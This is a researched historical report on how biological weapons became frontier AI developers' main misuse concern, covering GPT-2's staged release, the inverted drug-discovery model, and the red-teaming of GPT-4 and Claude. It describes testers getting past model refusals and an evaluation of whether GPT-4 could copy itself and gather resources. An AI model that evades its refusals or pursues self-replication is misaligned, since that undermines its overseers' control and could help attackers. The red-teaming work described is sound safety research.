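# How biological weapons became the leading catastrophic misuse concern of frontier AI developers

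## What AI developers meant by misuse before GPT-4

In their safety policies from 2023 on, the companies that build the most capable AI models treated help with biological weapons as the first and often the defining example of a use harmful enough to justify holding a model back. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its risks, tests and safeguards). Biology was one of many items on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 risks. By December 2023 it was a central case in the rules leading developers used to decide what was too dangerous to release. At least one textbook, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), has since put biological risk first among the misuse risks, ahead of cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

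A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. Grey and Segerie distinguish it from misalignment, where the system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, and from systemic risk, where the way AI fits into society causes harm that nobody intended. Catastrophic misuse is misuse that causes mass death or comparable damage. There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic". Grey and Segerie set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, but AI companies generally have smaller disasters in mind.

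CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI companies often handle the four as a single risk category, which is convenient but makes it easy to count evidence about one kind of weapon as evidence about another. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools, usually the internet alone. A model that recites an alarming page from a public encyclopedia gives its user no uplift, because the user could have read the page anyway.

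In red-teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find its weaknesses before release. A safety framework is a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which those rules require stronger safeguards. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Neither existed before 2023, so the evidence for what developers feared earlier comes from what they wrote about misuse and which models they held back.

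### The 2018 report on malicious use

The most thorough early attempt to work out what bad actors might do with AI grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. A year later 26 authors from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and OpenAI published the result. Two of the OpenAI authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, limited themselves to deliberate harm, using technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years. They sorted the threats into three domains:

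- Digital security, meaning attacks on computer systems. Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a personal message to trick them. AI could do the research and the writing, and so make a labour-intensive attack cheap.
- Physical security, meaning attacks on people and infrastructure with drones, driverless cars and other robots.
- Political security, meaning surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

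*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates each domain with invented scenarios, none of which involves a pathogen. In one, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside follows the finance ministry's own robots into the building, recognises the minister and explodes beside her. In another, an attacker uses an AI system to learn from a security robot administrator's online profile that she likes model trains, and she then opens a model train brochure that the attacker has infected with malware.

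Brundage and colleagues' underlying argument was more general than their examples. AI systems can do some tasks more cheaply than people can, anyone with enough computing power can run many copies, and new methods spread fast because researchers publish them, so more people will be able to carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. Under physical security, they listed the danger of giving low-skilled individuals attack capabilities that had previously required high skill, with a self-aiming sniper rifle as the example. This reasoning had not yet been applied to biology in 2018, but five years later people would make a very similar argument about chatbots and biological weapons.

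The paper did discuss biology. It listed biological engineering, nuclear technology and cryptography as dual-use technologies (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). It also recommended learning from biologists, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, which promoted a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous in order to understand a threat. The paper described that debate as a healthy example of arguing about how much to publish. The workshop's participants included a member of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction.

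Brundage and colleagues probably included no biological scenario because their workshop opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and because the AI systems that impressed people in 2017 recognised images, played games and imitated voices. None of those systems could answer a question about laboratory work. Weapons of mass destruction come up once in the discussion of how attack and defence would balance out, but as a target. Brundage and colleagues thought that an attack on facilities holding such weapons would be among the most harmful but also the least likely, since the organisations with most to lose would get good defences first.

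The five-year horizon of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* ended in February 2023, six months after GPT-4 finished training and a month before its release. The forecast therefore covered the period in which the biology debate began. It predicted quite a lot of what happened in that period, including faked video and automated phishing, but not a general-purpose model that could discuss science with anyone who asked.

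### Language models and the fear of bad text

OpenAI was the first developer to make a prominent release decision because of such worries. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and spam, and released only a much smaller version. A critic writing in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* summarised the fears as "spam or fake news" and noted a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release.

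In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, in which it would put out progressively larger versions and study how people used them between releases. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was 8 per cent of the size of the full model and the next about a quarter, and that selected research institutions got access to the full model to study its implications. The following version had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), about half of the full model's 1,558 million. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version changed its mind. It released the full model that November.

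In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 while outsiders ran tests, because it had decided that people might use the model to do harm. AI developers later took much the same steps over biological weapons. OpenAI's concern in 2019, though, was propaganda and spam, which societies already lived with.

These concerns changed little with GPT-3. The misuse section of its developers' 2020 paper listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and other deceptions that depend on writing. In 2021, DeepMind's Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a broad taxonomy of harms from language models. Malicious use was one of its six areas, and others included discrimination, leaks of private information and environmental harm. The malicious uses they covered were disinformation, fraud, surveillance, censorship, and help with code for cyberattacks or weapons.

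From June 2020 OpenAI could also observe real users, because it began offering GPT-3 through an API. Customers sent text to a model on OpenAI's computers and never held a copy themselves, so the company could see their requests and cut off their access. Almost two years later, it reported what it had seen in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report, had by then joined OpenAI and was also the first-named author of this post.

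OpenAI's main finding was that it had misjudged how people would misuse its models. It had worried most about influence operations, which are organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion, and had also prepared for people using Codex, its coding model, to write malware. It caught and stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes, including promotional spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output to guard against influence operations, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the bigger danger.

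OpenAI does not mention biology in the post. The classifiers it describes there (programs that flag unwanted text) looked for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. OpenAI's staff may have thought about biological weapons by March 2022 without mentioning them in a public post, but the post shows what the company considered worth telling other developers after two years of close observation.

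The post recommended releasing models carefully, watching what people do with them and adjusting. That works for spam, where there are many cases and each does limited harm, but it cannot work for a rare attack that kills a great many people, because the first observed case may be the catastrophe. A developer that ranked dangers by the abuse it had seen would never have put biological weapons first. It needed to rank them by another measure, such as the worst harm a future model might make possible, and to assess that by testing models before release.

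### The drug-discovery model run in reverse

In March 2022, the same month as OpenAI's post, a short paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* provided the best-known early example of AI and weapons of mass destruction, though the AI was not a language model. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) reported that the paper's authors came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina drug company; King's College London; and Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Swiss institute had hosted a conference on new technologies, and the organisers had asked the company to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. "The thought had never previously struck us," the authors wrote.

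To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues took software that the company used to propose new drug molecules. Such software generates candidates and scores them, normally deducting points for predicted toxicity. The team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the program then generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic. This took under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

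The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was only a model's prediction. They nevertheless worried that someone could make them, because many companies synthesize chemicals to order and, in the researchers' view, regulators check these companies poorly. They called for discussion at scientific conferences, ethics training for students (especially in computing) and a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also recommended that developers offer such models through an API, as OpenAI already did with GPT-3.

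The sharpest reply, *A different shade of grey* (2022), came a month later. In it, von Csefalvay accepted the technical point but called it obvious, since anyone in the field knew that an algorithm for reducing toxicity could also increase it, and the tools had been around for a long time. He denied that this brought a weapon any closer. He argued that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible and affordable to make, and that a weapon also needs practical properties that a toxicity score does not measure. He added that the agents states already know are deadly enough that hardly anyone has a reason to look for new ones. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hindered honest chemists without stopping anyone else.

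I find this persuasive on the threat itself.

This reply is persuasive about the threat itself, and nothing in the exercise contradicts it. The paper probably mattered more as an illustration. It gave people outside chemistry one memorable number, which was repeated more widely than the caveats. Tech Brew wrote that such algorithms "can easily be inverted to develop bioweapons", although the exercise had dealt with chemicals. The headlines at King's College London and over Hendrix's article used the term "biochemical weapons".

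Urbina's software was a specialised tool that widened what experts could design. The later fear about GPT-4 and its successors was that a general-purpose chatbot would help people with little training do work they could not otherwise do. Urbina's exercise involved no novices, so it could not test for this kind of uplift. Some pathogens also spread from person to person, which nerve agents do not, and this is a large part of the case for putting biology ahead of chemistry.

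Specialists in biosecurity (the prevention of deliberate or negligent release of dangerous biological agents) and researchers on existential risk had already worried about engineered pandemics for years, but AI developers barely mentioned them in what they published about misuse up to the spring of 2022. GPT-4 finished training that August. This report explains how a concern nearly absent from developers' thinking about misuse in 2019 became their leading one in 2023, with no known attack of this kind in between.

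## The expert testing of GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model, and released it on 14 March 2023. Before the release, more than 50 people tried to make the model misbehave, and some of them asked it about weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI reported the results in the GPT-4 system card. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted John Burden of the University of Cambridge, who found this unusual. Burden knew of policy papers that treated such risks as a future threat, but he could not recall a developer devoting paragraphs to what a particular system could do.

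### Who the testers were and how OpenAI chose them

The testers used several versions of the model. The most revealing was GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given very few safeguards. The testers also used later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI paid less attention to the raw model, which only continues the text it receives, because the experts found it hard to make it show the behaviour they were looking for. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

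Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts for *OpenAI’s red team*, in the Financial Times, and reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model. Most of her interviewees earned about $100 an hour. If those figures hold for all 50 experts, OpenAI bought between 500 and 2,000 hours of their time, for about $200,000 at most. It spread those hours over at least 13 fields, so biology's share was probably small.

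The fields were fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biorisk (the danger from harmful biological agents), cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI said it chose them mainly because they covered risks that people had already observed in language models and other AI systems, or because it had seen growing interest in them from users.

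Neither reason obviously explains the choice of biological weapons. Nobody had observed a language model contributing to a biological attack, and OpenAI's review of two years of misuse, published that March, had not mentioned the subject. More users may have been asking about biology, but OpenAI does not report that in the card.

A third explanation comes from OpenAI's own list of the exercise's weaknesses. OpenAI had picked testers with research or industry experience in the chosen fields, most of them with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it thought this probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Engineered pandemics were such a risk, at least among researchers who worried about human extinction. I think this is the most likely reason biology was included, though that is an inference.

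OpenAI started with a hypothesis about which areas were most dangerous, tested those areas and adjusted as it went. Someone therefore had to suspect biology before the tests could produce evidence about it. The experts then influenced the list of areas. *Red Teaming AI Systems*, OpenAI's notice for a later talk by Lama Ahmad, who led the expert testing programme, describes outside experts helping to draw up lists of the risks in their own fields.

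OpenAI has not said who first proposed testing GPT-4 for biorisk. In the system card, it thanked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation (an American policy research institute), for comments on drafts, but that doesn't show that he helped choose what to test.

### What the testers found out about weapons

OpenAI reported the results on weapons of mass destruction in a section of the card headed "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons". Sarah Shoker, a research scientist at OpenAI, ran this part of the testing. The credits of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the card, list only her under non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security.

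Her section treats nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons together. The testers tried to find out whether GPT-4 could provide the information needed to develop, acquire or disperse any of them. OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO. Gaulkin suspected that no announcement of a Silicon Valley product had done this before.

The main finding was that testers researched a set of questions faster with GPT-4 than with ordinary search engines, in some cases saving several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce information that was public but hard to find, and to explain it in terms a non-expert could understand. It thought this would most help individuals and groups without scientific training.

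That conclusion applied the 2018 worry about low-skilled attackers to weapons of mass destruction. Most later arguments about chatbots and biological weapons have the same form.

The evidence that GPT-4 saved time was thin, though. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, the number of testers who tried them or the average time saved. The testers chose the questions themselves, and because they were experts, the comparison could not measure how much a novice would gain. Gaulkin wrote that there had been no rigorous comparison of GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. This doesn't contradict the card, but the "several hours" is probably best read as an anecdote. OpenAI later ran a controlled test of GPT-4 on biology, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*.

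The testers also found many weaknesses in the model. Its answers were often too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained mistakes that would have delayed an attacker. Long answers had more errors than short ones, and requests for instructions with many steps were especially likely to produce vague or wrong answers. The model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, although it could alter some known ones.

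Many of the wrong answers sounded convincing, which makes the finding about untrained users harder to interpret. The people who would gain most from a clear explanation are also the least able to notice that it is false, and a bad answer that an expert would dismiss in a few minutes might set a novice back by months.

OpenAI cautioned that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to produce a weapon. Information was only one of several "ingredients", and an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences often make difficult to get. The testers had also not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

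Specialists outside the company agreed with the caveat. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research organisation in Washington, told Gaulkin that he was glad OpenAI had included it. From his reading of the card, the model didn't seem to provide the scientific steps between obtaining a material and having a usable weapon. Burden doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for an attacker, but thought the time saved was perhaps the more worrying part.

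OpenAI's list of ingredients included materials and equipment but left out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through laboratory work and find hard to pass on in writing. Much of the argument over chatbots and biology since then has been about whether a model can replace that skill, and a written test could not settle it.

### What Kahn and White tested

OpenAI named 41 testers in its acknowledgements but did not say who had tested what. Neither the company nor any tester Gaulkin contacted would give details of the weapons tests. Shoker explained on Twitter that the aim was to inform well-meaning readers without informing bad actors. That was a good reason for secrecy, but it meant outsiders could not check the findings.

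Two of the testers spoke to journalists in general terms. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, studied how AI might affect the risk of unintended war. She spent about ten hours testing the model, mostly a version without the safety training. She told Gaulkin that she had been looking for anything that made GPT-4 much more dangerous than Google. She found the detailed, step-by-step answers a little novel, but said, "I didn't think it was that scary."

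Kahn had examined disinformation, hacking and the corruption of data used by military systems, so her calm verdict is not evidence about biology. She also sounded less relaxed two weeks later. Murgia quoted her as saying that she had not expected such a detailed how-to when she looked at cyberattacks on military systems. In both articles she was judging the same ten hours or so of work. Murgia added that Kahn and other security testers had seen the answers become considerably safer over the months.

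Murgia opened her article with a result from Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, who had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. He had connected the model to outside sources of information, such as scientific papers, through plug-ins. He told her that the technology would help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but that it also brought a significant risk of dangerous chemistry.

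OpenAI described what is very probably the same work in the system card, without naming the tester. It put the account in a section on using GPT-4 with other software, separate from the weapons findings, and used a harmless cancer drug as the example. In the weapons section, testers failed to get new biochemical substances from the model, while in this one a chemist found new compounds with it. The add-ons probably account for the difference. White was also an expert who could tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

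The most alarming result of the testing was about chemistry, and it depended on extra software and a professor's knowledge. The technical report's only example of a fix for a weapons problem was also about chemistry. OpenAI had collected more training data so that GPT-4 would refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. Gaulkin reported that other testers had expertise in chemical weapons and in checking nuclear warheads. Neither article quotes anyone who tested the model on biology.

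### Where biology stood among GPT-4's risks

The GPT-4 system card listed twelve risks that OpenAI had explored, with no separate entry for biology. The proliferation of weapons was fifth, though OpenAI said in a footnote that the list was not meant as a hierarchy. The other risks were hallucinations (false statements), harmful content, unfair treatment of different groups, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviour, interactions with other systems, economic effects, the acceleration of AI development and overreliance.

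The overview at the front of the card is better evidence of what the company thought important. OpenAI singled out four findings there:

- GPT-4 could help someone try to identify private individuals if they combined it with outside data.
- It was not vastly better at cyberattacks than earlier models, but it might make some steps cheaper.
- Without safeguards, it gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities.
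- It was probably not yet able to copy itself to other computers and gather resources on its own.

The last finding came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems might escape human control. Its researchers gave the model a way to run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. They looked at whether this set-up could earn money and start more copies of itself if it had a rented server, a little money and paid access to a language model. OpenAI called this risk speculative.

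The overview does not mention biological weapons. The harmful activities in its third finding could include them, but OpenAI did not mention weapons there. The weapons testers had reported that the model saved time, so the omission was not due to a lack of findings. OpenAI included the findings on cyberattacks and self-copying even though those were largely reassuring.

An overview is short, and one omission could be an accident. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid advertising the subject, though a general sentence would have given nothing away. But much of the rest of the card fits the same picture:

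- The risk that OpenAI called "of particular importance" was a race between AI developers that lowered safety standards. It even hired forecasters to estimate how the release of GPT-4 might speed up such a race.
- Its automated tests measured how often the model produced hate speech, advice on self-harm and other illicit advice. OpenAI mentions no automated test for biology.
- When it filtered the training data for safety, it removed erotic text.
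- At the end of the card it asked for more research on economic effects, public participation, persuasion, long-term planning by AI systems and ways to understand how models work. It did not ask for research on weapons.

Biology did not dominate the proliferation section either. Only one of its findings is specifically about pathogens, a sentence noting that the model had some information about their genetics. The only exchange printed in the section is about biology, but OpenAI introduced it as information that was available online and too general to use for recreating anything dangerous.

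OpenAI did take biology seriously enough to pay for expertise in it. The main text of the technical report lists biorisk as one of four examples of the experts' fields, alongside long-term alignment, cybersecurity and international security. But in March 2023 the company was not yet treating biological weapons as the main danger.

### What later releases kept

After the GPT-4 exercise, OpenAI made a routine of recruiting outside experts to test its major releases, as it had done earlier in 2022 for DALL-E 2, its image generator. When it added the ability to interpret images, it again reported expert testers' findings, in *GPTV System Card*. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, a less Western group than the one in 2022.

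OpenAI also became more particular about who should test for biological risks. In 2022 it had mostly looked for expertise in a subject. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* later explained that most people who are good at breaking safeguards cannot judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, while most biologists have no experience of breaking safeguards, so OpenAI had started to pair them.

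Other companies were developing similar testing practices. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) recounts that Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and ran its own tests of Bing Chat, the chatbot it built on the model. The forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's own testing focused much more on biology.

This kind of routine helps keep biology on the agenda. Once a company has hired weapons experts for one release, it would have to explain leaving them out of the next, and each round gives them a stronger model to examine. But the same is true of the cybersecurity, disinformation and privacy experts OpenAI had recruited in the same way. The testing of GPT-4 can therefore explain why biology stayed on OpenAI's list, but not why it later moved to the top.

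The exercise also produced no rule for acting on what the testers found. OpenAI wrote that above some "safety critical threshold" developers should have assurance that a model is safe enough, but it named no such threshold for biology or anything else, and published none until its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. If a tester reported an alarming biology result in 2022, OpenAI could train the model to refuse, but it had published no level of ability at which it would withhold GPT-4.

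## Anthropic's biology testing and the White House demonstration

OpenAI had spread its expert testers over at least 13 fields, including biology, whereas Anthropic gave biology its own project. It asked scientists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm, to red-team the models behind its chatbot, Claude. Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair and a former United Nations weapons inspector, described the work to Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI risk in December 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, he said it had begun in February of that year.

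Anthropic had already published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, on 26 July 2023. Both accounts leave out the questions and scores because the details could help an attacker. Anthropic declined a journalist's request for more information that autumn, so outsiders have had to take the results largely on trust.

### What Gryphon asked the models

Anthropic and the experts first defined what would count as dangerous by working out which information mattered, how an attacker might combine it, and how accurately and how often a model would have to answer. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information, so one alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

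Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, covering every stage from choosing an agent to using it. The project's staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Anthropic gave them a secure interface to its model without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools, and they learned how to get past the model's refusals. The tests therefore measured what the model could produce, which was probably more than an ordinary user would get out of it.

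A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and make up an answer the next time. Gryphon therefore asked each question at least ten times. Ten tries are usually enough to show whether a model can answer a question at all, since even a model that is right only a fifth of the time has an 89 per cent chance of being right at least once. But they are a poor measure of how often it is right, because a model that is right half the time could easily score anything from two to eight out of ten.

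Gryphon also tested whether the models were improving, which required more precise measurement. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the models that simulated the performance of those from several months or a year earlier. If Casagrande meant 10,000 times per question, chance would move each score by only about a percentage point. He did not explain how the developers simulated the older models. They may have used smaller models, since Anthropic reported signs that its models became more capable as they got larger.

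Anthropic said the experts spent more than 150 hours on the work over six months. That is about four weeks' work for one person, which is little for a scientific study but was a lot for this subject at the time. If OpenAI had divided its expert hours on GPT-4 evenly among subjects, biology would have received about 150 at most.

### Accurate, but not reliably

The models answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and some of the critical ones nearly always. They also made mistakes and invented facts. Anthropic described the results slightly more cautiously, saying that its models could sometimes produce detailed, expert-level knowledge but did not do so often in most of the areas studied.

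Casagrande thought the answers could help experienced scientists with parts of the work that their training had never covered, and could give people with little or no scientific training guidance on the biology itself. One member of his team, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems at about a postdoctoral level.

This last finding comes closest to addressing tacit knowledge. But the person judging the advice already had the practical skill and could recognise a good answer. Gryphon did not test whether beginners could act on the advice in a laboratory.

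OpenAI had treated similar errors in GPT-4 mainly as something that would slow an attacker down. Gryphon had reason to think the errors were temporary, because the simulated older versions did significantly worse on its questions. Casagrande concluded that mistakes would be less of a problem in the next generation of models, perhaps as soon as 2024.

He thought the study had come at an unusual moment. His team would probably have judged the risk to be low a year earlier, because the models of that time did not understand scientific concepts, and models that could really help an attacker might already be available a year after the study.

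### From a trend to a forecast

In July 2023, Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do things that would otherwise be out of reach. It judged both effects to be small but growing fairly fast, and worried that the danger would become real in two to three years rather than five or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a Senate subcommittee the same time frame a day earlier, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). Fox News quoted him calling the forecast "a straightforward extrapolation".

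Two to three years from July 2023 meant between July 2025 and July 2026. Casagrande, drawing on much of the same work, thought 2024 was possible, so the data evidently did not establish the date very precisely.

There is still a good argument for taking the trend seriously, because a slight rise in a model's score on single questions could take it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at a task with many steps. Suppose an attacker needs 20 correct pieces of information in a row (an invented number, not Gryphon's). A model that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time gets all 20 right in about 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy, it gets all 20 right in about 82 per cent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the attacker catches none of them.

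Gryphon, however, had only compared newer models with older ones. Nobody had established the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, so the comparison could show that the answers were getting better, but not when they would be good enough to be dangerous. The figure of two to three years therefore depended on Anthropic's judgement.

Gryphon had measured the quality of the answers, and the extrapolation was right that it would keep improving. In 2026 The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* cited a test of difficult laboratory questions on which ChatGPT had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. It is much less clear that the extrapolation was right about what people could do with the answers. The same article cited research in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but were not particularly helpful with the full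 range of tasks needed to make a virus.

Gryphon's red-teaming also had no comparison group using only the internet. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so its claim about attackers who had only the internet was an informed guess. OpenAI's testers had compared GPT-4 with search engines, though only informally.

Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) argued that there was not yet enough evidence that language models increased the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a traditional search engine. It quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In her view, each stage of the work requires different, highly trained specialists, and a model cannot replace what they have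 learned by handling fragile living material.

Casagrande took the other side in the same article, saying that the models were much better at science than he had expected. But in his statement that December, he wrote that the red-teaming could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a language model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. He called it "a major shortcoming" that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to measure how much the models helped. A trial RAND had run with Gryphon was too small to settle the question.

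His caveats are clearer than Anthropic's. In July the company had said that the effects were probably small, and had mentioned the lack of a control group under future research. But it had also given a date for the danger, which is easier to remember and repeat than that caveat.

### Why a test project mattered

Anthropic called its biology work "a test project" for a general method, frontier threats red teaming, and did not claim to have shown that biology was the worst danger. In this method, specialists spend 100 hours or more with a model and then help turn what they learn into automated tests that the company can repeat. Anthropic wanted to use the method in many other fields and hoped it would also help with dangers it thought were further off, such as deception by AI systems.

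Anthropic said it was working on national security because governments already understand threats of this kind and people in national security have expertise that AI companies lack, so the two sides can work together. Anthropic did not explain in the post why it had started with biology rather than, say, cyberattacks.

Because Anthropic chose to spend 150 hours studying biology, anyone looking for evidence of a catastrophic danger from AI would find more of it for biology than for dangers the company had not studied. By July 2023, Anthropic could show officials a trend and a forecast for biology. Its post included no comparable findings on cyberattacks or persuasion, so its results could not show that biology was more dangerous than either.

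Biology also looked like a risk that a developer could reduce. Anthropic found that fairly simple changes in training helped its model distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and that filters made it harder to collect the series of expert-level answers an attack would need. It said that its public model already had these measures. It was more worried about models that anyone could download and adapt, because their users might get around any safeguards.

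In later work for Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who identified other ways to misuse biology, including attacks on ecosystems and on the biotechnology industry. Casagrande wanted to keep developers from looking at AI safety "with a narrow lens".

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), an opinion piece for TIME, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argued that AI safety work still concentrated on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglected states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives.

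### Who packed the box

White House officials heard about the danger before the public did. In April 2023, about two months after Gryphon started its work on language models, Casagrande brought a small black box of test tubes to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, where many White House staff work. The tubes held synthetic DNA, including ingredients that someone with the right skills might have used to make a deadly pathogen. He told the officials that a chatbot had helped work out what to put in them.

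This account comes from Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), a podcast episode in which the reporter Riley Griffin described what several people at the meeting had told her. Casagrande's team had posed as bioterrorists and typed questions into a chatbot, and he had put the box together himself. He called it a stunt. According to the podcast, Anthropic had hired him to test Claude, so a listener would naturally assume that Claude had helped to fill the box.

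The New York Times gave a different account in 2026, in which Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death and received accurate instructions. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box. An unnamed colleague then took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

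The two accounts are almost certainly about the same box. The New York Times placed the demonstration nearly three years before its article, which fits April 2023, and the contents match. But Esvelt appears only in the newspaper article and Casagrande only in the podcast.

Two separate exercises probably lay behind the briefing. Gryphon had been questioning Claude for Anthropic, and Casagrande could tell officials what his team had found. Esvelt had questioned ChatGPT and prepared the box, which Casagrande carried to the meeting. The New York Times is probably the better source on who packed the box, because Esvelt spoke to the newspaper. Bloomberg's sources are the better witnesses to what happened in the room, but they could not have learned who packed the box from seeing Casagrande arrive with it.

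If this is right, the prop that alarmed officials about AI came from a session with OpenAI's chatbot, not from the model Anthropic had hired Gryphon to test. Retellings have tended to omit this detail. A few months before the newspaper article, Hersman and Nelson wrote that the chatbot gave the recipe to Casagrande himself.

The box was weak evidence of uplift, whoever packed it. Esvelt is a professional genetic engineer, so his success doesn't show much about what a novice could do, and he might well have managed without ChatGPT. The demonstration showed that someone could obtain the pieces, but nobody had assembled them. Obtaining them has as much to do with how companies sell synthetic DNA as with chatbots.

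### What the box did to officials

There is fairly good evidence that the demonstration impressed the people who saw it. Officials who attended told Bloomberg that the chatbot's role had startled them more than the DNA itself. Griffin got her first tip about the box in 2023, so people were talking about it within months. Fox News reported that Amodei told the Senate that July that Anthropic had briefed government officials on its assessment and that all of them had found the results disquieting, though he was describing his own company's briefings.

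The effect on policy is harder to establish. Griffin thought that the box "really struck the imagination of Washington", and said her reporting suggested that these first briefings started a massive government effort on biological risk. Her account is the best evidence available because she had interviewed people who were there, but it is still a reporter's interpretation, and she did not name a decision that any official attributed to the box. The podcast then discusses the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October, but the timing does not show that the briefings led to it. Hersman and Nelson also wrote that the box had sent officials a powerful message, but did not say how they knew.

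The White House had other reasons to think about AI that spring. In early April, CNN's Jeremy Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Biden watched an aide ask ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song, and was impressed. Officials also knew from the recent Covid-19 pandemic what a virus could do. The box probably helped them connect the two subjects, but it is unlikely to have started the government's interest in either.

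## The papers of 2023 and their critics

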